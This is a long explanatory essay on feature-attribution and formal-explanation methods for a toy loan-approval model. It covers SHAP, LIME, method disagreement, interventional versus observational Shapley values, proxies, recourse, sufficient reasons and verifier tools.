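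Scores are useful partly because a list of 15 sets is hard to use. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021) calculates scores only from the smallest sets of changes that reverse the output. Its responsibility index gives a feature 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest such set that contains it. Applicant B can succeed by changing either income and payment record or income and employment, so all three features score 1/2. These scores correctly show that no single change is enough, but not that income is in both sets. Another index in the paper counts the sets that contain each feature, so income scores twice as high as the other two, but this index ignores how large the sets are. When features interact, one number per feature can't capture all of this information.

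### When methods disagree

A bank that runs several attribution methods on the same prediction will often get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

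To measure how common this is, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tables, news text and images. Two were LIME and Kernel SHAP, and the other four use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as a feature changes slightly. Computing gradients normally requires access to the model's internals, so much of the comparison covers methods that need more than black-box access.

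The amount of disagreement varied widely. For a neural network that sorted news stories by topic, two methods usually placed fewer than a tenth of their 11 highest-ranked words in the same positions. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. But the correlation between two of the gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, was only 0.001. Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features, and it was similar or greater for neural networks compared with a simpler model.

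Some of the disagreement between methods is only apparent. For Applicant A's income, the fit to her nearest neighbours gave a weight of zero and SHAP gave +5/24. Both are correct, because the fit describes small changes to her application and SHAP describes the distance from the average. But a ranked list of features doesn't show which of the two it describes. Nearly all the interviewees expected the methods to agree about which features came first, even though they knew that the numbers from different methods weren't comparable.

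Practitioners also lack a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed such explanations to another group of 25 people. About a third of the reasons they gave for preferring one concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because an accurate explanation of a badly flawed model should look wrong. The study also found that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve a conflict, but this figure comes from only 14 respondents.

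*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, examines disagreement between models rather than methods. Its main theorem is that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a bank trains two equally accurate models on data that include both salary and tax paid. One may rely mainly on salary and the other mainly on tax. A faithful ranking would then differ between the models, so it wouldn't be stable. Leaving the two features unranked would avoid this, but the ranking wouldn't be complete. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a ranking as a fact about borrowers, but it matters less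 to an applicant who wants to know what one model did.

### A limit on what scores can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more damaging result about single models, which applies to any complete and linear method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would have had on its own.

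Suppose a model uses only income, gives an applicant who earns £30,000 a score of 0.4, and gives an average score of 0.5. Under completeness, the attribution for income must be 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. But the model's score could be rising or falling with income at £30,000, because its scores at other incomes can always bring the average to 0.5. The attribution is the same either way, so the applicant can't use it to work out whether earning a little more would raise their score.

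The theorem extends this to models with many features. Imagine that someone looks only at the attributions and must decide between two descriptions of how the output responds to a feature near x, such as "rises" and "falls". Specificity is the chance of a correct verdict when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the chance when the second is true, each taken for the worst-case model. Under the theorem's assumptions,

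specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, and no way of reading the scores can guarantee anything better.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the features must be continuous around x, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. This excludes the yes/no loan model, but not a model that takes income in pounds. Bilodeau and colleagues say that features with more than a few distinct values would give a similar result. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined together, as ordinary neural networks are. The theorem doesn't apply when the model is known to be linear, because the scores then identify its behaviour.

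The worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, then tested whether the scores could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

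SHAP was designed to divide up the distance from a baseline, but people also use it to predict the effect of small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe without further knowledge of the model.

They advise deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. Suppose the question is whether a feature affects the output within a distance δ, and the output never changes faster than a known rate L. Then n random queries will detect an effect of size ε with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/Lδ)ⁿ. If L is 1, δ is 5% and ε is 1%, five queries will detect the effect more than nine times in ten. Ten features together require roughly 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number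 of features. L also depends on the model's behaviour throughout the region, which no finite number of queries can establish on its own. Narrower questions need far fewer queries. If an applicant who earns £30,000 wants to know whether £32,000 would have been enough, the bank only has to run its model once.

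## When features depend on one another

When a bank reruns its model with an income of £32,000 instead of £30,000, it leaves everything else in the application unchanged. Among real applicants, though, people who earn more also tend to have more savings, pay more tax and live in different places. The claim is that an explanation doesn't require complete knowledge of how features depend on one another. Whether that is right depends on whether the dependence is an interaction in the model or a statistical dependence in the data.

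### Interactions in the model

An explainer who can run the model doesn't need to know in advance how its features interact, because each run's output reflects those interactions. Applicant A has only her adequate income in her favour. The bank can run the model once with a clean payment record and once with long employment, then tell her that either would have reversed the refusal. It doesn't need to know that neither would help somebody without adequate income, because her income is adequate in both runs.

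Interactions cause more trouble when the explainer wants one score per feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that multiplies together independent features that each average zero. The average output is zero as long as any feature is unknown, so only the last feature to become known changes it. Every feature comes last equally often, so Shapley values divide the output equally. If three features have the values 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature scores 6⅔. Equal scores are defensible because the product depends on all three features, but nobody could tell from them that the model multiplies.

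An interaction can also hide a statistical dependence, and vice versa. König and colleagues show this for feature importance across a whole dataset, using the formula Y = X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂ with normally distributed features. In one version, c is zero and the features are independent. In the other, c is √6 and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both versions, each feature alone accounts for half of the variation in Y, and the two together account for all of it. In the second version, the interaction adds predictive power that appears only when both features are known, but the overlap between the features offsets it exactly, so a reader could not detect either from these figures alone.

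### Two ways to leave a feature out

To calculate the average outputs behind a Shapley value, a program has to fill in values for the features it treats as unknown. It can do this in two main ways. Here, S is the set of known features, x_S is the applicant's values for them, and X_R is the remaining features.

- Interventional scores draw the missing features from the population without regard to the known ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].
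- Observational scores draw them from people who share the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Researchers also call the first kind marginal or off-manifold and the second conditional or on-manifold. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two agree when the features are independent, which is why the choice between them did not affect the loan model's scores.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a tiny example to show how far apart they can be. A model receives two features and outputs the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The second feature is always equal to the first, and each is 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half. For instance, x₁ might be whether an applicant's payslip shows an adequate income and x₂ whether her tax record does. For an applicant with 1 in both fields, the average outputs are:

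| Known facts | Interventional average | Observational average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two features can be learned in two orders. In the interventional version, learning x₁ raises the average by 1/2 whether it comes first or second, and learning x₂ never changes it, so x₁ scores 1/2 and x₂ scores 0. In the observational version, whichever feature comes first raises the average by 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1/4.

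Both pairs of scores are correct, but they measure different things. The interventional scores measure how the output changes when someone changes one field and leaves the other alone. The observational scores measure how much someone could infer about the output from learning each fact. The tax record predicts the output as well as the payslip does, so it gets equal observational credit even though the model never uses it.

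This also happens when the copy is imperfect. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a case where x₂ matches x₁ only with probability p. The observational score of x₂ for the same applicant is then p/2 − 1/4, which is 0.2 if the fields match 90% of the time and zero if they match half the time. The interventional score is always zero.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Body mass index still received a nonzero observational score, because it was correlated with the features the model used.

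### Applicants who cannot exist

The interventional calculation has a problem of its own. To find the average output when only x₁ = 1 is known, the program fills in x₂ = 0 half the time. No applicant has a payslip and a tax record that disagree, so half of these queries describe somebody who cannot exist. This does no harm when the model ignores x₂, but it can matter a great deal for other models. Each of the four models below gives exactly the right output for every possible applicant, which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0):

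| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Interventional score of x₁ | Interventional score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₁ × x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) | 11 | −10 | 5½ | −5 |

The observational scores are 1/4 and 1/4 for all four models. The interventional scores vary only because the models behave differently on impossible inputs. Training examples come from real applicants, so nothing in training would have corrected the last model's output of 11 on such an input.

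That doesn't make the interventional scores wrong. If a clerk mistyped the tax record, the impossible input would actually occur, and the first two models would treat the applicant very differently. Someone who wants to contest an error in her file needs to know which field the model reads. But the scores are a poor guide to the decision on her application if they mostly reflect outputs that no correct application could produce.

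### Kumar and colleagues, and the replies

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". Interventional scores depend on the model's answers to inputs unlike any in its training data. Observational scores avoid these inputs, but the explainer has to know how the features are related, which can mean a separate distribution for each of the 2^d sets of known features. With 30 features, that is more than a billion distributions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) confirms that these distributions are typically unknown and that researchers have to approximate them. The explainer therefore also needs a model of the applicants.

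Observational scores also depend on which features the explainer lists. In the payslip example, x₁ scores 1/2 if it is the only feature, 1/4 if the explainer adds the tax record, and 1/6 if she adds another perfect copy, although the model and the applicant haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different scores, depending on whether the auditors counted a sensitive feature and its exact stand-in as one feature or two. One proposed remedy averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a redundant effect gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the result then depends on how much the explainer already knows about causes.

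Janzing and colleagues had already argued that interventional scores are right in principle. The original SHAP paper defined its scores observationally and then approximated them by assuming that the features were independent. They think SHAP should have been calculating this approximation in the first place, and that later attempts to "improve" it were a mistake, because a program's inputs cause its output whatever the causal relations in the outside world. A feature that the program does not use has no effect on the output and should score zero.

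Chen and colleagues replied to Kumar and colleagues that the better version depends on whether the explainer wants to be "true to the model" or "true to the data". A refused applicant wants to know about the bank's particular model, so they recommend interventional scores for her. They tested this with a linear model of default risk trained on Lending Club records. They ranked each applicant's features by each version of the score, then reset up to ten features to their averages, one after another. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than following the other ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because a feature's interventional score in a linear model is β(x − μ), where β is its weight, x is the applicant's value and μ is the average, and this is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is reset to its average. The experiment confirms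 that interventional scores describe the model, but it doesn't show that an applicant could change one feature at a time.

Chen and colleagues illustrated the opposite case with gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Observational scores identified more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they also credited genes the model had dropped. However, interventional scores worked about as well with a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This approach took seconds, whereas the observational calculation took six hours.

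Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make a stronger case for observational scores, arguing that interventional ones can be wrong even about the model. They trained a program to detect outliers among records with 20 features. In normal records all 20 features roughly agreed, and in outliers the first five disagreed with the rest. The program detected every outlier, so a good explanation should give those five features the largest scores. Interventional scores failed this test in a quarter of explanations when the data had very little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Observational scores failed much less often. An outlier detector is an especially hard case for interventional scores because it responds to combinations that don't belong together, and filling in features independently creates many more of them. The problem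 would probably be smaller for a model with few interactions.

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, writes that the choice between the observational and interventional versions is "not a settled matter" and that the two estimate different quantities. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the observational version as standard, while Gnasso reports that recent releases of SHAP's program for tree-based models use the interventional version by default. SHAP's documentation lists the default setting as "auto". Someone who receives a chart of scores could easily not know which version it uses. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting scores into direct and indirect effects. The tax record's 1/4 would then be entirely indirect.

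### When race is not in the model

Doshi-Velez and her colleagues suggested testing for racial bias by changing only the race on an application. This test can miss a model that uses proxies, which are other fields that stand in for race because they statistically depend on it.

Suppose a city has two racial groups of equal size, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second live in its northern half. A bank's model refuses everyone from the north and approves everyone else, so it refuses 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Changing the race field never changes an output, because the model doesn't use it. Lenders in the United States did something similar, known as redlining, when they refused to lend in neighbourhoods with many Black residents. Kumar and colleagues cite redlining as the classic case of a proxy.

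For an applicant from the first group who lives in the north, counting refusal as 1, the scores are:

| | Race | Address |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0.50 |
| Observational | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The observational scores show a connection that the interventional ones don't, but they don't prove that the bank has discriminated. If the model used payment records instead of addresses, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second had missed payments, the scores would be the same. Neither kind of score shows whether the bank has a good reason to use a feature.

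Frye and colleagues show that proxies can make a model look much fairer than it is. If the other features determine someone's sex, one can replace the sex field in the model's formula with a calculation from those features. The new model gives the same outputs for all realistic inputs without using the field. Frye and colleagues tried an approximate version of this with a neural network that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. After further training that penalised dependence on sex, the network made the same predictions as before for 98.5% of the data. The interventional score for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero, while the observational scores for the original and retrained networks were similar. An auditor who relied on the interventional score would have concluded that the extra training had removed the dependence on sex, even though it had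 hardly changed the predictions.

A dishonest developer could also make a discriminatory model look fair. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against realistic applicants but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. To catch this, a checker has to test the model on realistic applications, which requires knowing which combinations of features occur in practice.

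In the example of the divided city, a simpler check is to compare the refusal rates of the two groups. This requires the race and the output for many applicants, but not the model's weights or any attribution scores. Chen and colleagues similarly acknowledge that analyzing correlations can identify proxies without Shapley values. The pattern is in the outputs for the whole population, so even a perfect explanation of one refusal could leave it out.

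### Advice about what to change

A third applicant, Applicant C, has long employment but neither adequate income nor a clean payment record. The model refuses her, but it approves her when the bank changes only the income in her application to an adequate one. The bank can therefore truthfully tell her that an adequate income would have been enough. She finds a better-paid job with a new employer and applies again. Her income is now adequate but her employment is short, so she matches Applicant A on all three features and the model refuses her again.

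The bank's explanation was faithful to the model, but it failed as advice because the action that improved one feature made another worse. Knowing the statistical dependence between the features wouldn't have helped, and might have misled the bank. If people with long employment usually have adequate incomes, the bank might expect her to end up with both. But that correlation compares different people, and she needed to know the causal effect of changing jobs on her own application.

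The word "interventional" can be misleading. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real features from the inputs a program receives, and their interventions change only the inputs. This lets them ignore how the real features affect one another. That is an advantage for explaining the program, because the bank can edit one field on a form without changing the others. It is a drawback for advising Applicant C, who can't change her salary without doing something that may affect her other fields.

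Recourse is what someone can do to reverse a decision. Biradar and colleagues credit Karimi and colleagues (2021) with reframing the search for recourse as a search for the best intervention. Under this approach, the adviser starts with an action rather than a different application. He works out how the action would change each of the applicant's features, including those she didn't set out to change, and then runs the bank's model on the result.

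Side effects can also make an applicant's task easier. Suppose another bank adds an applicant's income to twice her savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 10 scores 50. If her savings stay the same, she needs a raise of £10,000. But if she would save a quarter of any raise by the time she reapplied, a raise of r thousand pounds would add r + 2 × r/4 = 1.5r to her score, and about £6,700 would be enough. Someone who knew the model's weights, one for income and two for savings, would still have to find out elsewhere how much of a raise she would save.

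Biradar and colleagues say that the causal relations between features are usually unknown in practice. Their own method assumes that no feature causes another, which they acknowledge makes it less general. An adviser only needs to know how a proposed action would affect the features that the bank's model uses, not a causal model of everything. For Applicant A, paying off her debts until her record is clean probably wouldn't shorten her employment or lower her salary, so the simple explanation gives her good advice. Applicant C's case was harder because the most obvious way to raise her income was to change jobs.

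### Which dependencies each question needs

The part of the claim about dependence between features is true for some questions and false for others:

| Question | Interactions in the model | Statistical dependence in the data | Causal relations in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a particular change to the application have changed the output? | Only for the applications compared, and running the model includes them | Not needed | Not needed |
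| How much did each input move the output from the average? (interventional scores) | Needed across the population, through many runs | Needed only among the features left out | Not needed |
| How much does each fact reveal about the output? (observational scores) | Needed across realistic inputs | Needed for every set of known features | Not needed |
| Do refusals follow race through other features? | Not needed if the outputs for many applicants are available | Needed between race and the outputs | Not needed to find the pattern |
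| What should the applicant do? | Needed for the application she would end up with | Not enough | Needed for the effects of the proposed action |

The claim's supporters usually have the first question in mind, and they are right about it. Answering the others requires more information, but much of it is about applicants rather than the model. A bank that understood every weight would still have to collect data to find proxies, and it would have to learn what happens to people who change jobs.

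## Conditions that guarantee or reverse an output

A sufficient reason is a set of facts that was enough to settle an output, and a contrastive reason is a set of facts that would have reversed the output if changed. Both are closer than attribution scores to the "few factors that mattered" in the claim. They also have exact definitions, so computer scientists have been able to prove how hard they are to find and to check.

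### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines both in the same notation. For an input x and a set S of its features, (x_S; z_R) is an input that copies x on the features in S and some other input z on the remaining features, R.

- S is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if f(x_S; z_R) = f(x) for every possible z.
- S is a contrastive reason for f(x) if f(z_S; x_R) ≠ f(x) for at least one z.

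Applicant A has adequate income but neither a clean payment record nor long employment. The two missing facts together are a sufficient reason for her refusal, because the model refuses everyone who lacks both, whatever their income. Neither is sufficient alone. Her payment record is a contrastive reason, since changing it would get her approved, and so is her employment. Applicant B has none of the three facts in her favour, and her reasons look different:

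| | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | No clean record and short employment | Payment record; employment |
| Applicant B | Inadequate income; no clean record and short employment | Income and payment record; income and employment |

The output can't change while any sufficient reason stays intact, so a contrastive reason must include at least one feature from every sufficient reason. Applicant B's refusal is overdetermined. It has two sufficient reasons with no feature in common, so she has to change at least two facts to reverse it.

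Adding features to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient, so the whole application is always a sufficient reason, but not a useful one. Researchers therefore look for reasons that are small in one of two senses. A reason is subset-minimal if no part of it is sufficient on its own, and smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Applicant B's smallest sufficient reason is inadequate income. Her lack of a clean record and her short employment together form a subset-minimal reason, because neither is sufficient alone, but it isn't the smallest.

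### Reasons that usually hold

Guaranteed reasons are often too long to be practical. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, cite psychological research that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once. The usual remedy is to accept a reason that holds with at least some probability δ when z comes from a distribution of inputs:

- S is a δ-sufficient reason if Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ.
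- S is a δ-contrastive reason if Pr(f(z) ≠ f(x) | z_R = x_R) ≥ δ.

If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the model refuses three-quarters of those without a clean payment record, so Applicant A's record is a sufficient reason at a threshold of 0.75. If instead 90% of applicants had adequate income and, independently, 90% had long employment, the model would refuse only 19% of those without a clean record, and A's record would be a poor explanation of the refusal. A probabilistic reason therefore depends on the bank's other applicants, as a SHAP score does.

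In 2018, the developers of LIME introduced anchors. An anchor is a set of an input's features such that changing the other features is unlikely to change the model's output. The method estimates that likelihood by running the model on a sample of altered inputs, typically near the original, so it needs only black-box access. If no possible change to the other features could change the output, the anchor would be a sufficient reason.

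### Counterfactual explanations

Contrastive reasons are closely related to counterfactual explanations, which describe a nearby input that gets a different output. People usually cite a 2017 proposal by Sandra Wachter and colleagues for the idea, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues trace it to a 2014 paper on classifying documents that one of them co-wrote.

A contrastive reason says which features to change, and a counterfactual also says what to change them to. The two are equivalent for yes/no features, but not for a feature such as income in pounds. There, "your income" is a contrastive reason, while "£32,000 instead of £30,000" is a counterfactual and probably more useful to the applicant. Which counterfactual is nearest depends on the distance measure. Counting the changed features favours one large pay rise over a small rise combined with slightly larger savings, while measuring the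 size of the changes could favour the opposite.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues narrow the search by asking what would happen if a piece of evidence were absent. In their example, a bank flags a card payment because it took place abroad. To test whether the location mattered, the explainer replaces it with the cardholder's own country and runs the system again. If the payment was at a casino, the explainer can likewise replace that category with the one in which the cardholder spends most often. This method tries one replacement for each feature instead of every possible value, but it misses any reversal that depends on a less typical value.

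They also warn that a decision may not follow directly from one model's prediction. A bank might lend to someone with a fairly high risk of default if the interest rate is high enough. Someone who explains the decision by rerunning only the model that predicts default could then give the wrong reason, so the rerun has to include every step from the application to the decision.

### A short reason can cover millions of applications

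A guaranteed sufficient reason is a short statement about a large number of inputs. Suppose the bank's form asks for 30 yes/no facts, and the bank tells an applicant that three of them were enough for a refusal. The bank is claiming that the model would refuse all 2²⁷ possible applications, about 134 million, that share those three facts. If the bank named only two of them, the claim would cover twice as many. A shorter reason is easier for the applicant to read but harder to establish, because it has to hold for more applications.

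A checker with only black-box access would have to try all 134 million, because the last one might be an approval. Knowing the weights can make this much easier. If the loan model's weights are 2, 1 and 1 and its cut-off is 3, nobody with an unclean record and short employment can get more than two points, which proves that Applicant A's reason is sufficient. The same kind of proof would work for a points system with 30 facts. Establishing a sufficient reason therefore generally requires knowing either the model's weights or its complete behaviour over a large region, but only the explainer or checker needs that knowledge.

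A counterfactual is much easier to verify. If the bank says that a clean record would have got Applicant A approved, it can check this with one run of the model. Proving that a counterfactual is the smallest possible is harder. If changing four of the 30 facts reverses the decision, the bank still has to rule out all 4,525 ways of changing three or fewer.

The same asymmetry helps an applicant dispute a claim of sufficiency. If the bank told Applicant A that her short employment was enough by itself for a refusal, she could refute the claim by finding one successful applicant with equally short employment.

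A strict sufficient reason must also hold for applicants who can't exist, such as someone whose payslip and tax record don't match, so it may include facts that don't matter for any real applicant.

### How hard the search is

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how the difficulty of such tasks depends on the type of model. They assumed that the explainer has the complete model, including its weights, so their results concern how much calculation the tasks require, not access to the model.

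| Task | Decision trees | Linear models with a cut-off | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that reverses the output | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the completions that give a particular output | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

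"Polynomial time" means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which computers can usually manage. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes", such as a change that reverses the output, but nobody knows a method that finds such evidence quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check evidence for a "no", such as a completion that breaks a proposed sufficient reason. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still because they put one search inside another, as when the explainer has to find a set of features for which every completion gives the same output. #P-complete problems are hard in a similar way, but they involve counting solutions rather than finding one.

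The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find in a linear model because each feature changes the score by a fixed amount. One ranks the features by how strongly they support the output, then fixes them in that order until the remaining features can't reverse it. No such ranking exists for neural networks in general. Barceló and colleagues prove that neural networks can represent any logical formula, so deciding whether some setting of the remaining features changes the output can be as hard as deciding whether a formula can ever be true, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Depth seems to make explanation harder. Under further assumptions, including a limit on the number of digits in each weight, finding the fewest feature changes that reverse the output is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

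In a balanced decision tree of 1,023 yes/no questions, the ten answers on an applicant's path are a sufficient reason for the output, and a clerk could read them off. Dropping unneeded answers one at a time quickly makes this reason subset-minimal. Yet finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even when the whole tree is open to inspection, so knowing the whole model isn't always enough to find its best local explanation.

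These results concern the worst case. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast method can solve an NP-complete task for every model of that type. A fast method might still work on the models that banks train, and Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that a finer analysis would look for the properties that make particular models hard to explain in practice. Eight queries would reveal everything the loan model does even if it were written as a neural network. The hardness results also concern finding the smallest reason, which few people need. An applicant given a true reason with three facts loses little if a two-fact reason also exists.

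### When a global explanation is easier to find

One would expect it to be harder to explain all of a model's outputs than one of them, but Bassan, Huang and Katz show that the opposite can be true. Their global version of a δ-sufficient reason averages the probability of an unchanged output over all inputs. The loan model, with all eight kinds of applicant equally common, shows how it differs from the local version:

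| Features held fixed | Chance of the same output, for Applicant A | Average chance, over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| Income | 25% | 81.3% |
| Payment record | 75% | 56.3% |
| Income and payment record | 50% | 87.5% |
| Payment record and employment | 100% | 62.5% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

Fixing Applicant A's income lowers her figure from 62.5% to 25%, because her income is adequate and makes a refusal less likely. But fixing another feature never lowers the average across applicants, a property called monotonicity. Each extra feature sorts applicants into narrower groups, and on average the model's outputs vary less within a narrower group. Rises in other applicants' figures outweigh the fall in Applicant A's.

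Monotonicity makes a simple algorithm reliable. The algorithm starts with all the features and drops them one at a time until dropping any one more would push the probability below δ. If dropping features can never raise the probability, no smaller part of the final set is enough, so the set is subset-minimal. Without monotonicity, the algorithm may stop too soon. Suppose a model accepts a form if its two yes/no answers agree, and 90% of people, independently, answer yes to each question. It accepts someone who answered no to both. Fixing both answers guarantees acceptance, and fixing only one gives a 10% chance. With δ at 80%, the algorithm therefore keeps both, although fixing neither gives an 82% chance.

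The results depend on the distribution of inputs:

- For decision trees with independent features, a computer can find a subset-minimal global δ-sufficient reason in polynomial time. The local version is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, even if all inputs are equally likely. (That hardness comes from the probabilities, since the strict local version takes only polynomial time.)
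- For neural networks and for ensembles of trees, the global version takes polynomial time if the distribution is a fixed set of recorded inputs. This holds for contrastive reasons too. No polynomial-time method exists for the local versions unless P = NP.

Getting close to the smallest global reason depends on how the gain from fixing a feature changes as other features are fixed. In the loan model, fixing the payment record raises the average by 3.1 percentage points if nothing else is fixed, by 6.3 points if income is, and by 12.5 points if income and employment both are. When features are independent, gains in global sufficiency never shrink as the set grows (supermodularity). For global contrastive reasons the gains never grow (submodularity), and a standard algorithm that adds the most useful feature at each step gets within a known factor of the smallest set. With a fixed dataset,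 that factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. Global sufficient reasons have a weaker guarantee, which also depends on how much the gains vary. Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding a local reason within any bounded factor of the smallest.

These results don't show that understanding a whole model is easier than explaining one refusal. A global reason here is a single list of features that works well on average. Income and payment record reach 87.5% over all applicants, but knowing both for Applicant A leaves her result at 50%, no better than chance. A strict global reason, which must work for everybody, has to include every feature that ever makes a difference, which for the loan model means all three.

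Koriche and Bounia also object to using recorded inputs as the distribution, since they cover a negligible fraction of the possible inputs when there are many features. If each application has 30 yes/no facts, ten thousand records would cover at most 0.001% of the possible applications, and an explanation based on them could miss important interactions. Their own method handles independent features when every combination is possible. With high probability, it finds a set of at most k features that is close to the best of that size, although the computation grows steeply with k. It queries the model without looking at the weights, so black-box access is sometimes enough even for a global explanation.

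### Programs that prove a reason sufficient

Verifiers are programs that use a network's weights to prove statements about many inputs at once. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a tiny network whose three inputs are 0, 1 and 1. To test whether the last two inputs are a sufficient reason for the output, the verifier fixes them and lets the first take any value from 0 to 1. One neuron doubles the first input, doubles the second, and adds the third, so its value is between 3 and 5. The verifier carries such ranges through the network and finds that the chosen class must score between 46 and 55, and the other class between 15 and 22. These ranges don't overlap, so the network picks the same class whatever the first input is, and the last two inputs are a sufficient reason. This single calculation covers infinitely many values of the first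 input, but it uses every weight that affects the two scores.

The verifier shortens a reason by checking whether each feature can be freed, one at a time. Each check requires a separate proof. The verifier can't free several features together just because each can be freed alone. For example, no single change helps Applicant B, but some pairs of changes do.

Bassan and colleagues speed up the proofs by merging neurons that behave similarly. They construct the reduced network so that any reason sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original, and they restore neurons when a proof fails. They tested this on three kinds of image and compared the results with anchors:

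| | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network, from its layer sizes | 0.4 million | 4.2 million | 0.6 million |
| Pixels in the image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Pixels in the sufficient reason when time ran out | 204 | 308 | 231 |
| Average time for a complete search | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Anchors that were truly sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |

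The reasons have a guarantee, but they contain hundreds of pixels, which is more than "a few factors". The guarantee is also narrower than the original definition, because it covers only changes to the other pixels of at most 0.01 for the digits and road signs and 0.001 for the photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a loan, the equivalent would be a guarantee that the refusal would stand if the applicant's savings were a few pounds higher or lower.

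Computing an anchor took about a second or less per image, but most anchors failed even this narrower test. That is a serious problem for anyone who presents an anchor as a guarantee. It is weaker evidence that anchors do their intended job badly, because they are meant to allow exceptions and a single rare exception is enough to fail the test.

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) describe a program that frees many pixels at once. It calculates a limit on how far each pixel could push the output towards another class, and frees a batch only if the limits add up to less than the network's margin of safety. The limits can overestimate a pixel's effect, so the program sometimes keeps a pixel it could have freed. Even so, on one road-sign network it found sufficient reasons averaging 322 pixels in about 7 seconds. An earlier verifier, VeriX+, took about 185 seconds, and its reasons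 were longer, averaging 338 pixels, even though they were proved subset-minimal and the newer program's were not.

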